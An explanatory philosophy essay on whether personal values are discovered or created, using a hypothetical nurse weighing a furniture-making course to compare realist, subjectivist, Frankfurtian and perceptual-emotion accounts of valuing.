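# Whether personal values are discovered or created by the valuer

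## What the question asks and what could answer it

A personal value is something a person treats as important in guiding and judging her own life, such as independence, craft or family. People often say they discovered what matters to them, as if it had been there all along, but they also say they decided what to live for. Philosophers have long disputed which description is right, and psychologists have more recently studied the question with experiments, long-term surveys and interviews. The dispute has a precursor in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious, or whether the gods' love makes them pious. Katja Maria Vogt notes that, in the terms of present-day philosophy, the puzzle may seem to be whether value is independent of attitudes or conferred by them.

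Suppose that Nadia, a nurse, is offered a place on a one-year furniture-making course and would have to leave her ward to take it. For two years she has spent her free weekends repairing chairs that her neighbours throw out, and she has always described this as a way of switching off. Before she replies to the college, she wants to know what she really values. After a week of thinking, she concludes that craft is one of the things that matter most to her. Did she discover that this was true, or did she make it true?

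### Worth, attitude and knowledge

The answer depends on which of three questions one is asking. The question of worth is what makes craft worth valuing for Nadia, which is different from the fact that she values it. The question of attitude is what makes it true that she values craft. An evaluative attitude is any state of mind that treats something as good, bad or important, such as caring, approving or judging worthwhile. The question of knowledge is how Nadia can tell that she values craft. None of these questions is about mere preference, which is a ranking of one option above another and may or may not express a personal value. Nadia prefers oak to pine, for example, but she would not judge her life by that preference.

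Worth and attitude are easy to confuse, since people who value something usually also think it valuable. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, argues that a person can do either without the other. Someone can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them (an example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir), since a person can in principle judge any number of things worthwhile but can care about only a limited number. Kubala also invents Rafael, who thinks that professional sport wastes the spectators' time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, reads up on the German players, and feels frustrated when Spain scores in the final, a reaction he takes to be fitting. On Kubala's account, Rafael now values football, at first without noticing, and may still deny that it has any value after someone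 points this out.

Kubala disagrees here with Samuel Scheffler, who sets four conditions on valuing a thing for its own sake. The person must believe that the thing is good, be susceptible to a range of emotions about it, experience those emotions as fitting, and tend to treat considerations about it as reasons for acting. Kubala drops the belief condition and keeps the other three. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* surveys other accounts, some of which identify valuing with judging a thing good, while others combine judgment, motivation and emotion. Tiberius gives a combined account in *A philosophical approach can help you identify what truly matters*. She defines values as important and relatively stable goals that have taken root in a person's emotions and that the person endorses on reflection.

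Once we distinguish a thing's worth from a person's attitude toward it, one can be found and the other made. Nadia might think that good furniture has a worth that doesn't depend on her, but that she did not value craft until she committed herself that week to giving it a central place in her life. She would then have found the worth and made the attitude. Or she might think that joinery deserves a year of her life only because she cares about it, and that the caring grew unnoticed over two years of weekends. In that case, her caring made the worth, and she discovered that she cared. Thomas Nagel's view of what he calls optional pursuits allows this second combination. He writes that "they acquire value only because of the interest we develop in them", which is a claim about worth and leaves open whether the interest was chosen or developed unnoticed.

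Nadia could learn what she values in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes an example of Krista Lawlor's in which a woman named Katherine, standing by her son's crib, finds herself thinking "have another". She can't tell from the words alone whether she wants a second child or is only daydreaming, so she imagines holding a newborn, notices that she feels happy, and infers that she wants one. Nadia could likewise imagine herself at a workbench and notice how she feels. Or she could think about furniture-making instead of herself, and take her verdict on what is good and bad about it as her answer. The inference resembles discovery and the verdict resembles decision, but neither settles how the attitude came about. Nadia could, for example, create a value at 34 and discover it at 40 by observing herself.

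### Detection, creation and a view between them

On a detection view, a person finds values that already exist, which may be in the world or in herself. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, describes the value realist as holding that value is discovered out in the world and is not a product or projection of human attitudes. When Kirwin came to like Rothko's paintings, it seemed to her that they had always had a depth she had been unable to see, not that her preferences had merely changed. To find values in oneself, Tiberius suggests imagining that one must leave Earth with only a few possessions. She would take her ukulele, and this makes her realise how much she values music, even at times when she makes no room for it in her life. Kirwin's example concerns the worth of the paintings and Tiberius's concerns an attitude of her own, so a philosopher can accept one form of detection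 and reject the other.

Creation views hold that choice, commitment or valuing itself creates a person's values, or the worth of what she values. Steinert (2023), in *Philosophy and Value*, describes the version about worth, called subjectivism, which holds that an object has value only because a person's attitude confers it. Constructivism, a related but more elaborate view, holds that whatever follows from a person's own evaluative attitudes determines her reasons and the worth of things for her. The strongest creation view about values as attitudes is that people choose their fundamental values without any prior values or reasons to guide them. New Ideal's *Values Are Made, Not Found* reports a milder view from a talk by Gregory Salmieri. Following Ayn Rand, he rejects the idea that values are preferences already present deep inside a person, and says that valuing is something people must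 choose, learn and practise.

A person could create a value without being able to choose it. If subjectivism is true, craft has worth for Nadia because she cares about it, but she may have had no more say in caring about it than in whom she fell in love with.

Charles Taylor, in the essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), defends a view between these. He argues that human beings are self-interpreting animals. What a person tries to get clear about is itself partly an interpretation, so becoming clear about it alters it. He rejects the idea that words for feelings only describe feelings that would be there anyway, because people who acquire a subtler vocabulary of emotion, from a novel for instance, often find that their emotional life has become subtler too. He also rejects the idea that thinking makes it so, because a person cannot force just any new description on herself,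 and others can rightly call some of the descriptions she adopts inauthentic or wrong-headed. On this view, Nadia's weekends would have given her a mixture of absorption and relief that she had never named. She could not have named it a love of money, but by naming it a love of craft, and not a need to get away from the ward, she would have given it a more definite shape, which would then guide what she noticed and wanted.

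### Four tests

These views imply different things about Nadia's case, and four questions bring the differences out.

- The error test: could Nadia have been wrong about her values beforehand?
- The timing test: was the value there before she asked?
- The method test: would another way of asking have led her to another answer?
- The endorsement test: when she endorses craft as a value of hers, is that evidence for the fact, or part of the fact?

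Suppose that in the spring, before the offer, Nadia told a friend that repairing chairs was just a pastime. This may have been false if her value was already there for her to detect, but if her decision in the autumn created the value, it was true at the time and became false later. Kubala uses Rafael's case to argue that such errors are possible. People can also believe they have an attitude they lack. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Kate believes that she distrusts her mother because her therapist said so, when in fact she trusts her mother. A person can also be right that she values something and wrong about what it is. Kubala considers whether Rafael values only the buzz of the tournament, and suggests watching whether he still follows football after the tournament ends. The comparable check for Nadia would be whether she still wants to repair chairs during a long holiday, when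 there is no ward to get away from. If errors of these kinds occur, they count against the idea that thinking you value something makes it so. They do not decide between detection and Taylor's view, since Taylor also allows that people can be wrong about themselves.

It is hard to establish when Nadia came to value craft. Shah and Velleman, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, point out that someone who answers "do you believe there will be a third world war?" by thinking about geopolitics may form a new belief on the spot and then report it as hers. Nadia may likewise have formed a new value during her week of thinking about furniture. Kubala uses Robert Audi's distinction between a belief that a person already holds but has not articulated and a mere readiness to form the belief. Audi drew it for beliefs, but it also applies to values. Nadia may have valued craft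 in the spring without saying so, or she may only have been the kind of person who would come to value it on being asked. She would give the same answer in the autumn either way, but how she felt and acted before anyone asked could show the difference, such as whether she turned down other things for the sake of the chairs or minded when a weekend went by without them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* has a useful example for the method test. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer needs good light to judge its colour, but when the light comes on, the chameleon turns green to match the carpet. The light needed to see the colour has changed it, and on a brown carpet the observer would presumably have reported a different one. Similarly, a careers adviser who asks Nadia about salary and security, and a friend who asks when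 she last lost track of time, may each be changing what she values by how they ask. If she gives them different answers, though, a defender of detection can still say that one of them asked badly. Different answers count against the detection view only where there is no better reason to trust one way of asking than the other to reveal what was already there.

The endorsement test goes back to Socrates. Take the following equivalence, in which the arrow means that each side is true exactly when the other is:

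Nadia values craft ↔ Nadia judges, under good conditions, that she values craft.

Believers in detection and believers in creation can both accept this equivalence. They disagree about what the philosopher Crispin Wright calls the order of determination: whether she judges so because it is true, or it is true because she judges so. Wright examined this question for intentions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Good conditions for judging one's own intention include having the concept, paying attention and not deceiving oneself. The last condition is a problem because ruling out every form of self-deception rules out every way of being wrong, so the equivalence holds trivially, whichever way the determination runs. Wright therefore presumes that a person is not deceiving herself unless there is evidence that she is, such as conduct that conflicts with what she says. Given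 that presumption, he thinks the best explanation of why judgment and intention agree is that the person's judgment fixes what she intends, though evidence of self-deception can override it.

Values probably do not work quite like that. *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, a summary of a book on the subject, accepts that saying "I intend to spend more quality time with my kids" can help to make it true, but only in a limited range of cases. Nadia can form an intention to enrol by making up her mind, but she cannot bring herself to feel dismay at a badly glued joint that way, and most of the definitions above count such feelings as part of valuing craft. So her endorsement could be at most one component of the value. Whether it is even that depends partly on the definition. Tiberius makes reflective endorsement part of what a value is, so anyone who follows her has partly answered the endorsement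 test before looking at any case. On Kubala's account, Rafael values football while refusing to endorse it, though he does consider his frustration fitting, which is a thin kind of endorsement.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument is the main source of evidence about worth, and it can also show which combinations of answers are consistent. Experimenters can vary whether a person chooses, or how someone asks her, and see whether her attitude changes, which bears on the timing and method tests. They can also compare people's explanations of their choices with what actually moved them. In a study Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, people choosing among identical products said they preferred one for its quality, though its position in the display seems to have driven the choice. Wilson later accepted that such results concern the unconscious causes of decisions,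 so they do not show that people are wrong about what they currently want or feel. Surveys that follow the same people over years can establish the order in which changes happened and how stable they were. Taylor objects that anyone who chooses the statements for a questionnaire has already interpreted the respondents' values, and may have done so wrongly; defenders reply that the answers correlate with behaviour regardless. Life stories show how a person understands the history of her values, but she tells them afterwards, so a story of discovery is weak evidence that there was something to discover. All these empirical methods bear on attitude and knowledge, but none can establish worth on its own, because, as Steinert notes, drawing on John Dewey, being desired is different from being desirable. Suppose an experiment showed that choosing the course would make Nadia care more about craft.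 With the added premise that caring confers worth, it would follow that her choice had made craft more worth valuing for her. A realist who rejects that premise could accept the same result and conclude only that Nadia had changed.

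## Arguments that personal values are found in the world or in one's own will

If value realists are right, craft was worth valuing before Nadia repaired her first chair, and her week of thinking only helped her see this. Personal values are a hard case for realists because people hold different ones and nobody thinks they ought to agree. Suppose one of Nadia's colleagues finds woodwork tedious and spends her weekends singing in a choir. If the two nurses disagreed about a patient's blood pressure, at least one of them would be wrong, but it would be strange to say that about their choice of chairs or choirs. Kirwin asks why, if both people are looking at what is already there, they don't see the same thing.

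Many realists respond by giving up realism about personal values. Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, set out to defend the objectivity of ethics, yet he later wrote that optional pursuits get their value from our interest in them. He thought one would have to be "dotty" to think this value comes from the things pursued.

The realist may have to concede more than hobbies. Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, imagines two people invited to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley can't stand it. Intuitively, the dancing gives Ronnie a reason to go and gives Bradley none. Since we know nothing else about the two men, the difference in what they like, or some psychological difference that goes with it, must explain the difference in their reasons. Schroeder uses the case to introduce the Humean Theory of Reasons, which he defends. On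 this theory, the kind of psychological fact that explains Ronnie's reason explains every reason anyone has, and in the same way. This makes it hard to see how everyone could have a reason not to do wrong, whatever they are like, and Schroeder regards this as the main source of the theory's interest. The example does not establish the theory by itself, because a realist can accept that some reasons are like Ronnie's and deny that all are, though she then has to explain why there are two kinds.

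### Kirwin's expertise model

Kirwin avoids that burden by not making the concession. She begins from pluralism, the view that there are many kinds of value, so that craft and choral singing can both be good without either being better. She then argues that people have unequal abilities to perceive these values, and she calls this ability expertise. She models it on ordinary expertise. A janitor who walks into a professor's study sees a banana skin in the paper bin, while the professor sees that someone has disturbed his papers. A botanist notices a rare orchid from Borneo on the windowsill, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. Each notices something different that is really in the room.

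Kirwin proposes that value is like the study. One person hears what is good in classical music and another is more easily moved by the blues, perhaps because of what their parents played or how acute their hearing is. Such accidents explain how each listener acquired an ability, but they don't show that there is nothing for the ability to detect. On this account, two years of broken chairs trained Nadia to see something her colleague misses. Some philosophers explain how such seeing works by treating emotions as perceptions of value.

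One objection is that this view implausibly makes the colleague mistaken. Kirwin considers the objection for ice cream, where realism seems least plausible. She compares someone who dislikes a good flavour to a colour-blind person, who misses something but is not thereby wrong about colour, though she may make false judgments as a result. Someone can also prefer peanut-butter-cup to vanilla without thinking it the better flavour. So Nadia's colleague is not mistaken in being bored in a workshop, but she would be if she concluded that there was nothing good about furniture-making.

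Kirwin also thinks that some abilities exclude others, so a shortage of time does not explain every difference between people. For example, she believes that opera has real value but suspects that learning to appreciate it fully would weaken her socialist commitments. Tolstoy found an opera rehearsal repulsive because he noticed the exhausted performers and the money spent on the production. Kirwin thinks opera is both good and bad, so Tolstoy was right about much of what he saw but wrong to deny opera's value.

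Her answer to Schroeder's case follows from this. She agrees that Ronnie's and Bradley's preferences explain why their reasons differ. But she thinks a preference is an ability to see a value, and that the value of dancing ultimately gives Ronnie his reason.

The model shows that realism is compatible with proper differences between people. Kirwin claims no more for it than that, and she says she offers no argument for realism itself. It is less clear that expertise is anything more than liking. A whisky blender might be able to name every note in a glass and enjoy none of them. Kirwin would presumably have to say that he can't see the whisky's value. But then seeing that value seems to require enjoying the whisky, and Schroeder could accept the same facts and call the enjoyment a desire. To tell the two accounts apart, we would need a way to establish that a person has the expertise without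 first asking what she likes. Music offers something close to this, since a friend can point to a passage in a Beethoven quartet and say what it expresses. But Kirwin allows that expertise can be entirely inarticulate, and it is hard to think of a check for those cases.

### Whether the feeling of discovery is evidence

The main argument for realism here comes from how a change of values feels. With sushi and whisky, as with Rothko, Kirwin felt that she was coming to see something already there. She raises the worry that people may simply be disposed to admire whatever they currently like, which would make every change of taste look like progress. She replies that some changes feel like losses. In her twenties she went alone to art-house films, and now she watches reruns of crime dramas. She doesn't think her present taste is confused, but she believes she has lost some of the patience and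 intellectual stamina that the films required.

This answers the worry about self-flattery, but it doesn't favour realism over its rivals. Kirwin evidently still values patience and intellectual stamina, so she can judge her evenings by that standard even if it comes from her own attitudes. She grants that others besides realists can also explain such experiences.

A feeling of discovery supports realism only to the extent that we would be less likely to have it if realism were false. If people gave things worth by consciously deciding to, they would normally remember deciding. Kirwin remembers no such decision about Rothko, so her experience is some evidence against that form of creation. It is hardly any evidence against the view that worth comes from attitudes people develop without noticing, because developing one would feel much like discovery. Schroeder's theory even predicts that Ronnie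 will attend to the party and not to himself. On that theory, Ronnie's reason is that there will be dancing, and his desire is only a background condition that makes this fact a reason for him.

Harry Frankfurt denies that anything is important apart from what people care about. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), he suggests that people who feel bound by morality are aware that they have no choice, and "locate this inescapability in the object instead of in its actual source", which is their own will. He is writing about moral truths, but the explanation extends easily to a painting that someone can't help admiring. Another reason to distrust the feeling that value lies in the object would be the evolutionary argument that natural selection shaped our evaluative attitudes without regard to any independent facts about value.

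Part of the experience is accurate on any of these views. Someone who learns to tell a peaty whisky from a smoky one has discovered a real difference between them. The dispute is over whether the whisky's goodness was also there to be discovered, and introspection does not seem to distinguish noticing a quality from coming to like it.

### Caring and what a person cannot help

Even if Kirwin is right about worth, Nadia can't tell from her expertise whether to spend the next year on nursing or craft. She has been a nurse for years and presumably sees the value of nursing at least as well as that of craft. Kirwin herself thinks that some comparisons between values have no determinate answer. Frankfurt, on the other side of the debate, makes a similar point. He says we reasonably take no interest in many things we acknowledge as valuable, because they don't fit into our lives. A person who wants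 to know how to live therefore needs to know what to care about, which she can't learn from a list of valuable things.

For Frankfurt, caring about something is more than wanting it. Someone may want to flick away a crumb and be content for the desire to vanish. A person who cares about something also wants to keep wanting it, feels that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and tends to revive it if it fades. By this standard, Nadia's enjoyment of her weekends is not enough to show that she cares about craft, but she does care about it if the prospect of losing interest would trouble her.

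Frankfurt argues that importance always depends on caring. A thing that makes no difference, or only a trivial one, can't be important, so a thing is important only if the difference it makes is important. That difference must then be important for some further reason, and so on without end. He thinks this regress can stop only at something people care about. On this view, a thing can still be important to people who have never heard of it. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks because the Greeks cared about health. A realist can reply that the regress begins only if everything important gets its importance from its effects. If relief from pain matters in itself, the regress can stop there without appealing to what anyone cares about.

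Frankfurt and Kirwin disagree most directly about parents' love for their children. Frankfurt says his children are valuable to him because he loves them, and that parents have loved children they recognised as having no particular merit. Kirwin says being a parent gives someone a special view of a value the child really has, which is why other people's children seem less remarkable. But a nursery teacher might come to see everything that is wonderful about a child and still not love him as his parents do, and the parents wouldn't exchange him for an equally wonderful one. Frankfurt's account fits this better, since he defines love as concern for a particular thing that nothing else could replace. Kirwin allows that parental love may involve more than seeing the child's value, but anything more would need a different explanation.

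Although Frankfurt thinks importance depends on us, he doesn't think it is up to us. We can't love something, or stop loving it, just by choosing to, and what we love limits what we can bring ourselves to do. He calls these limits volitional necessities. David Hume remarked that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Frankfurt agrees that the preference contains no logical error, but says that a person with a sound will could not act on it because she would find it unthinkable. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* recounts a less extreme example from Frankfurt's earlier essay *The Importance of What We Care About*. When Martin Luther said that he could do no other, he knew that in one sense he was able to do otherwise, so the impossibility was neither logical nor causal.

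This lets Frankfurt explain how people discover what they care about. Someone may judge an action appropriate, or even required, and then find that she can't go through with it. Suppose Nadia decides it would be sensible to refuse the college place, writes the email, and for three evenings can't bring herself to send it. She may have learned something about her will that she had missed while deliberating. Frankfurt writes, "The will is a thing as real as any reality outside us." He regards such facts about a person's will as objective in the sense that they are outside her voluntary control, and she can be wrong about them.

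Nadia's failure to send the email is weak evidence, though. She may be afraid of regret or simply tired, and failing three times doesn't show that she could never send it. Frankfurt separates volitional necessity from addiction and compulsion: the addict submits unwillingly, whereas the lover is wholeheartedly behind the love that constrains her. This distinguishes the cases in principle, but to apply it Nadia would have to know whether she is wholehearted, and Frankfurt admits that people are often wrong about themselves. Even a real inability could have formed during the week of deliberation, so finding one would not settle the timing test.

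Many personal values also fall short of necessity. Frankfurt's clearest examples of necessity are staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and keeping some contact with other people, which he thinks almost nobody can help caring about. He adds that individuals have necessities of their own, which can change over a lifetime but not at will. Nadia, however, might care about craft for thirty years and still be able to give it up if her family needed the money.

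### Wholeheartedness and decision

Frankfurt also gives decision a large role, although his views described so far suggest that people discover their values in themselves. In his earlier work, a person makes a desire her own by forming a higher-order desire, a desire about which of her desires should move her, and committing herself to it decisively. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, by Peeters, quotes Gary Watson's 1975 objection that this is arbitrary. If the first desire needed a second to make it hers, the second should need a third, and calling the commitment decisive only dismisses this problem without solving it.

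Frankfurt took up the objection in his essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness*. According to *Frankfurt II*, a set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he compares the person to someone who checks a sum repeatedly. She settles on an answer when she judges that she will find no further conflict, so her stopping isn't arbitrary. But a sum has a right answer before anyone checks it, so the comparison fits discovery better than creation. When a person's desires conflict, she instead decides to embrace one, and the other becomes an "outlaw". According to the notes, Frankfurt doesn't analyze what this decision amounts to.

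The 2004 lectures that became *Taking Ourselves Seriously* suggest that the decision serves to make a desire one's own. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden desire to kill his beloved son. He has the desire but recoils from it, so he says that it is not true that he wants to kill his son and that he has no reason to, not even a weak one. Making a desire one's own, which he calls identification, means taking responsibility for it, whatever caused it. People usually do this without noticing, and they take sides only when they resist a desire or it conflicts with another.

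Frankfurt says that a person's will doesn't change just because she resolves that it should, and that wholeheartedness is no more under her immediate control than love is. *Frankfurt on Caring and Wholeheartedness* gives the example of Martin, who has tried spending more time at home, found it a chore, and now resolves to come to care about his family's interests. He can make that resolution in an evening, but he will have to wait to find out whether it works. The earlier essay conflicts with the lectures if it means that a decision is enough to make someone wholehearted, but not if it means only that a decision can start the process or remove an obstacle.

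Frankfurt's claims therefore address different questions. His claim that importance depends on caring addresses the question of worth, and puts him against the realists. His claim that people can't help much of what they care about addresses the question of attitude, since it describes what caring consists of, and his description of someone who finds that she cannot go through with an action concerns knowledge. Decision also belongs to the question of attitude, but it settles only whether a desire Nadia already has will count as her own when she works out what to do. The philosopher Scanlon distinguishes two senses in which an attitude might be hers. She might deserve credit or criticism for it, or it might be part of who she is. A decision to side with craft against a secure salary could plausibly settle whether the attitude is hers in the first sense on the day she makes it, but the second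 seems to depend on what she goes on to feel and do.

Frankfurt also argues that unless each of us discovers limits to what we can care about, our decisions will be arbitrary and our wills too empty to be our own. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues instead that a person can form cares autonomously while other options remain open to her. If that is right, Nadia could come to care about craft in a way that is fully her own, even though she could have brought herself to stay on the ward.

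## Emotion as a way of detecting value

When Nadia looks at a well-cut dovetail joint, her eyes show her its shape and colour, but not that it is admirable. If people perceive values, as Kirwin thinks, they must use something besides the ordinary senses. According to the perceptual theory of emotion, they use their emotions. Fear presents a dog as dangerous and admiration presents a joint as admirable, much as sight presents a poppy as red.

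Deonna and Teroni's *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?* distinguishes the ideals that drive people's lives, such as friendship, from properties of particular things, such as being amusing, shameful or dangerous. Theories of emotion deal with these properties rather than with personal values, so they bear first on the question of worth. Nadia can admire a surgeon, for example, without wanting to perform surgery herself.

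### Tappolet's perceptual theory

A rival theory holds that emotions are judgments, so fearing a dog is judging it dangerous. But someone can judge that Tokyo is a dangerous place to live without being afraid of living there, and a baby can be frightened before it can judge anything dangerous. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, avoids both problems. Someone can see a jagged mountain range without having the concept "jagged", and Tappolet thinks fear can likewise present something as fearsome to a creature that has no concept of the fearsome.

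Her main argument is an analogy between emotions and sensory experiences. Both feel a certain way and occur without a decision. Nadia can't choose to admire a joint, just as she can't choose to see snow as orange. Both also respond to what is there and can be mistaken, which is why we criticise someone who fears a harmless spider. Finally, both vary by degree. For example, intense fear is appropriate towards a furious bull but not towards a mildly irritated cow.

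Emotions also resemble perceptions in that they can persist when they conflict with our judgment. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Likewise, a visitor to a zoo may fear a tiger while knowing that it is securely caged. If her fear were a judgment that she was in danger, she would be contradicting herself, but on the perceptual theory her fear is something like an illusion. Tappolet adds that sometimes the judgment is at fault instead. Someone who judges a street safe at night but feels afraid anyway may be right to be afraid. Similarly, Nadia has always described her repairs as a way of switching off, but if a good joint moves her, that description may need correcting.

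The philosopher Bennett Helm objects that stubborn emotions, unlike illusions, seem irrational. It isn't irrational to see a half-submerged stick as bent when one knows it is straight, but it does seem irrational to go on fearing a dog one knows to be harmless. Tappolet explains the difference by arguing that emotions are plastic. People can't retrain their eyes to see the stick as straight, but over time they can change what frightens them, so it makes sense to ask them to try. Young rhesus monkeys, for instance, come to fear snakes only after seeing other monkeys fear them.

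This seems a good answer to Helm, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to learn about value from their feelings. Two years of repairs may have trained Nadia's admiration to pick out good joinery, but two years of watching videos of handsome workshops might have trained it to pick out expensive tools instead. Tappolet says that emotions misfire more often than not, since people fear many harmless things and get angry at many people who have done nothing offensive. She makes this point against philosophers who defend emotions as reliable indicators of value, and claims only that emotions make us aware of value when nothing interferes. If emotions misfire that often, Nadia can learn from her admiration only if she has some way to tell when it is working properly.

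### Reasons, timing and attitudes

Michael Brady's objection starts from how we justify our claims. If someone asks Nadia why she thinks a cabinet is brown, she can answer that she sees it, and in good light that is normally enough. If someone asks why she thinks its maker is admirable, answering "because I admire him" doesn't justify her claim. In *Emotional Insight*, Brady argues that a frightened person does not normally conclude from her fear that she is in danger, but looks for facts that would show whether the fear is correct.

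Tappolet replies that this has more to do with values than with emotions. Whatever is admirable is admirable because of its other features, so we can always ask which features those are. She also accepts that admiration is unjustified if it rests on an unjustified belief about what someone has achieved. She claims only that an emotion gives a person some reason to accept the matching judgment, unless something counts against it.

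That claim survives Brady's objection, but it gives emotion a modest role. Once Nadia has pointed to the tight joints and the matched grain, an onlooker may think that these facts alone justify calling the cabinet good and that her admiration adds nothing. A defender of the perceptual theory could answer that someone might list every such fact and still not see why they make a cabinet good, and that feeling supplies this understanding.

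In *Emotion as Position-Taking*, Jean Moritz Müller (2018) argues that an emotion is a way of taking a position for or against something in light of a value that is already apparent. He observes that it would be odd to say that Maria fears an approaching motorbike, but not because it seems threatening to her. He infers that the threat must have appeared to her before she felt afraid, so her fear can't be what revealed it. He borrows the phenomenologist Dietrich von Hildebrand's metaphor that in perception the object speaks and we listen, whereas in joy at a landscape we speak.

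De Sousa (2022), in *Who Needs Values When We Have Valuing?*, replies that apprehending something takes time. Before anyone sees red, the visual system has to compare the responses of different cones in the retina, and this comparison is part of seeing red. Registering a threat and feeling afraid could similarly be stages of one process. De Sousa also asks what faculty is supposed to detect a value before we feel anything about it, and complains that Müller doesn't say.

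The reply shows that the perceptual theory is coherent, but it doesn't remove the difference Müller noticed. The response of the cones causes people to see red, but nobody offers it as a reason for seeing red, whereas Maria offers the motorbike's speed as her reason for being afraid. It is still disputed whether a motorbike can seem threatening to someone who does not yet feel any fear. If it can, Maria's fear is a reaction to a discovery she has already made. Jérôme Dokic and Stéphane Lemaire, whose argument Tappolet discusses, raise a similar worry. They think that the evaluative information in an emotion comes from beliefs, habits and past experience. Nadia's admiration would then draw her attention to something she had already learned at her workbench.

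Deonna and Teroni used to defend a perceptual theory but gave it up. One reason is that a person can see only what is in front of her, but she can have emotions about things she remembers, imagines or merely believes, even something as abstract as the lack of justice in her country. An emotion always needs some other mental state to provide its object. Another is that if a remark amuses Maria and irritates Michelle, it is natural to say that they take different attitudes to the same remark, whereas on the perceptual theory they perceive different properties of it.

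Deonna and Teroni treat each type of emotion as an attitude that consists in feeling one's body ready to act in a certain way. An angry person feels ready to retaliate, and an ashamed person feels a tendency to disappear from view. On this account, fear does not represent danger, but it is correct only if its object is dangerous. Similarly, if Mary believes that it is raining, her belief is about the weather and not about truth, but it is correct only if it is true that it is raining.

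Milona (2021) defends the perceptual theory by extending the analogy. Perceptualists can distinguish fear from anger by what each represents, much as we can distinguish sight from hearing. Tappolet thinks the word "perception" matters little, and would accept "quasi-perception" for a state that represents value without being a judgment. But her disagreement with Deonna and Teroni is substantive, because they deny that emotions represent value at all. If they are right, Nadia's admiration can still be correct or incorrect, but she can't treat it as showing her the joint's worth in the way her eyesight shows her its colour.

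### Sentimentalism and the comparison with colour

All these philosophers agree that an emotion can fit its object or fail to. This may sound like realism about worth, but Deonna and Teroni point out that it excludes only strong forms of subjectivism. Sentimentalists accept it too, and use it to explain what value is. In their view, a thing is valuable in some respect if a certain emotion fits it:

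A cabinet is admirable ↔ it is fitting to admire the cabinet.

Sentimentalists explain the left side by the right, but they don't mean that a cabinet becomes admirable whenever someone admires it. D'Arms (2014), in *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, gives the example of a man on a date who laughs sincerely at a story told by a woman he finds attractive. The next day he retells it to a friend and realises that it wasn't very funny, even by the standards of his own sense of humour. He might also fail to laugh at an excellent joke because he detested the person telling it. For D'Arms, a sense of humour is a fairly stable part of a person's tendencies to be amused, and it excludes amusement caused by attraction or drink. Nadia can therefore partly check her admiration by seeing whether it lasts when her company and circumstances change.

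John McDowell relied on the same idea when he compared values with colours. Philosophers call colours secondary qualities because we can't explain what redness is without mentioning how red things look to us. Roughly, a tomato is red if it would look red to people like us in suitable light. So the tomato is still red in a closed cupboard, and someone who sees it under a green lamp can be wrong about its colour. McDowell used the comparison against J. L. Mackie, who thought objective values would be too strange to exist because merely recognising one would have to motivate a person. According to McDowell, this seems strange only if we think of values as unconnected with human responses.

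McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, stresses that the comparison between value and colour is not exact. Red things elicit a certain experience in us, whereas valuable things merit a response. An advertisement might elicit admiration for a badly made cabinet that does not merit it. McDowell also calls our understanding of what is valuable "a work in progress", so our present responses do not settle which things have value. If people had been unable to recognise the value of certain things, those things would still have been valuable.

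David Wiggins defends a related position, "sensible subjectivism", and D'Arms calls both positions "sensibility theories". On these theories, a value and the response to it can only be explained together. We can't explain what it is to be funny without mentioning amusement, or explain amusement without mentioning finding something funny. *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* uses the term "no-priority" for views on which neither the value nor the response comes first. Value is then not wholly made, because Nadia can admire a cabinet that doesn't deserve it, and not wholly found, if finding means coming across something we could describe fully without mentioning human feeling.

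In *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, Elijah Millgram objects in verse to comparing values with colours. He points out that anyone can change a thing's colour by putting a coat of paint between it and the observer. If values were like colours, it should be possible to change them by interfering with our responses in a similar way. McDowell could answer that such interference would change only the response a thing elicits, not the response it merits. But this answer depends almost entirely on the word "merits", and it is not obvious what makes a response merited. If a cabinet merits admiration because it is admirable, the explanation is circular. A no-priority view accepts the circle because people can still argue about particular cases, for example by pointing to the cabinet's joints and grain. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, doubts that McDowell can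 achieve both his aims, because on one reading McDowell secures realism but fails to answer Mackie, and on the other he answers Mackie but puts realism at risk.

De Sousa concludes that we should stop looking for value in the object. Heat is in the flame, but pain is our response to it. Similarly, he thinks that danger is an objective likelihood of harm, and that "the frightening" is only our fear projected onto dangerous things. Individual reactions become a shared value when people discuss them and find that others react similarly. This puts him close to the creation views, although he still thinks that fear of something harmless is unfitting. He and McDowell could agree about which cabinets to admire and which dogs to avoid, so we cannot use such cases to decide between their views.

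Personal values raise a further problem for sentimentalists, who have to say whose responses count. D'Arms notes that we allow more leeway in what people like than in what they admire. If Nadia's colleague finds a dovetail joint dull, McDowell can say, much as Kirwin does, that the colleague is blameless but is missing something. This would be harder to say if the colleague admired the joint but had no wish to make one. To choose among the things she admires, Nadia may have to consider emotions that involve her own situation more directly, such as envy.

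### What Nadia's envy could tell her

Suppose Nadia visits a cabinet-maker during her week of thinking. He took the same course ten years ago. She watches him plane a drawer until it slides shut silently, and she suddenly feels envious. She is ashamed of her envy because he has been generous with his time.

Her shame concerns whether it is right to envy him, which is separate from whether the envy fits. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson are the philosophers best known for insisting on this distinction. In his discussion of Velleman, D'Arms gives the example of an offensive joke, which may be funny even if there is good reason not to laugh at it. Similarly, Nadia's envy may be ungracious, and it may also be useful if it pushes her to answer the college. But her envy is fitting if the cabinet-maker has something good that she lacks, and neither fact shows whether he does.

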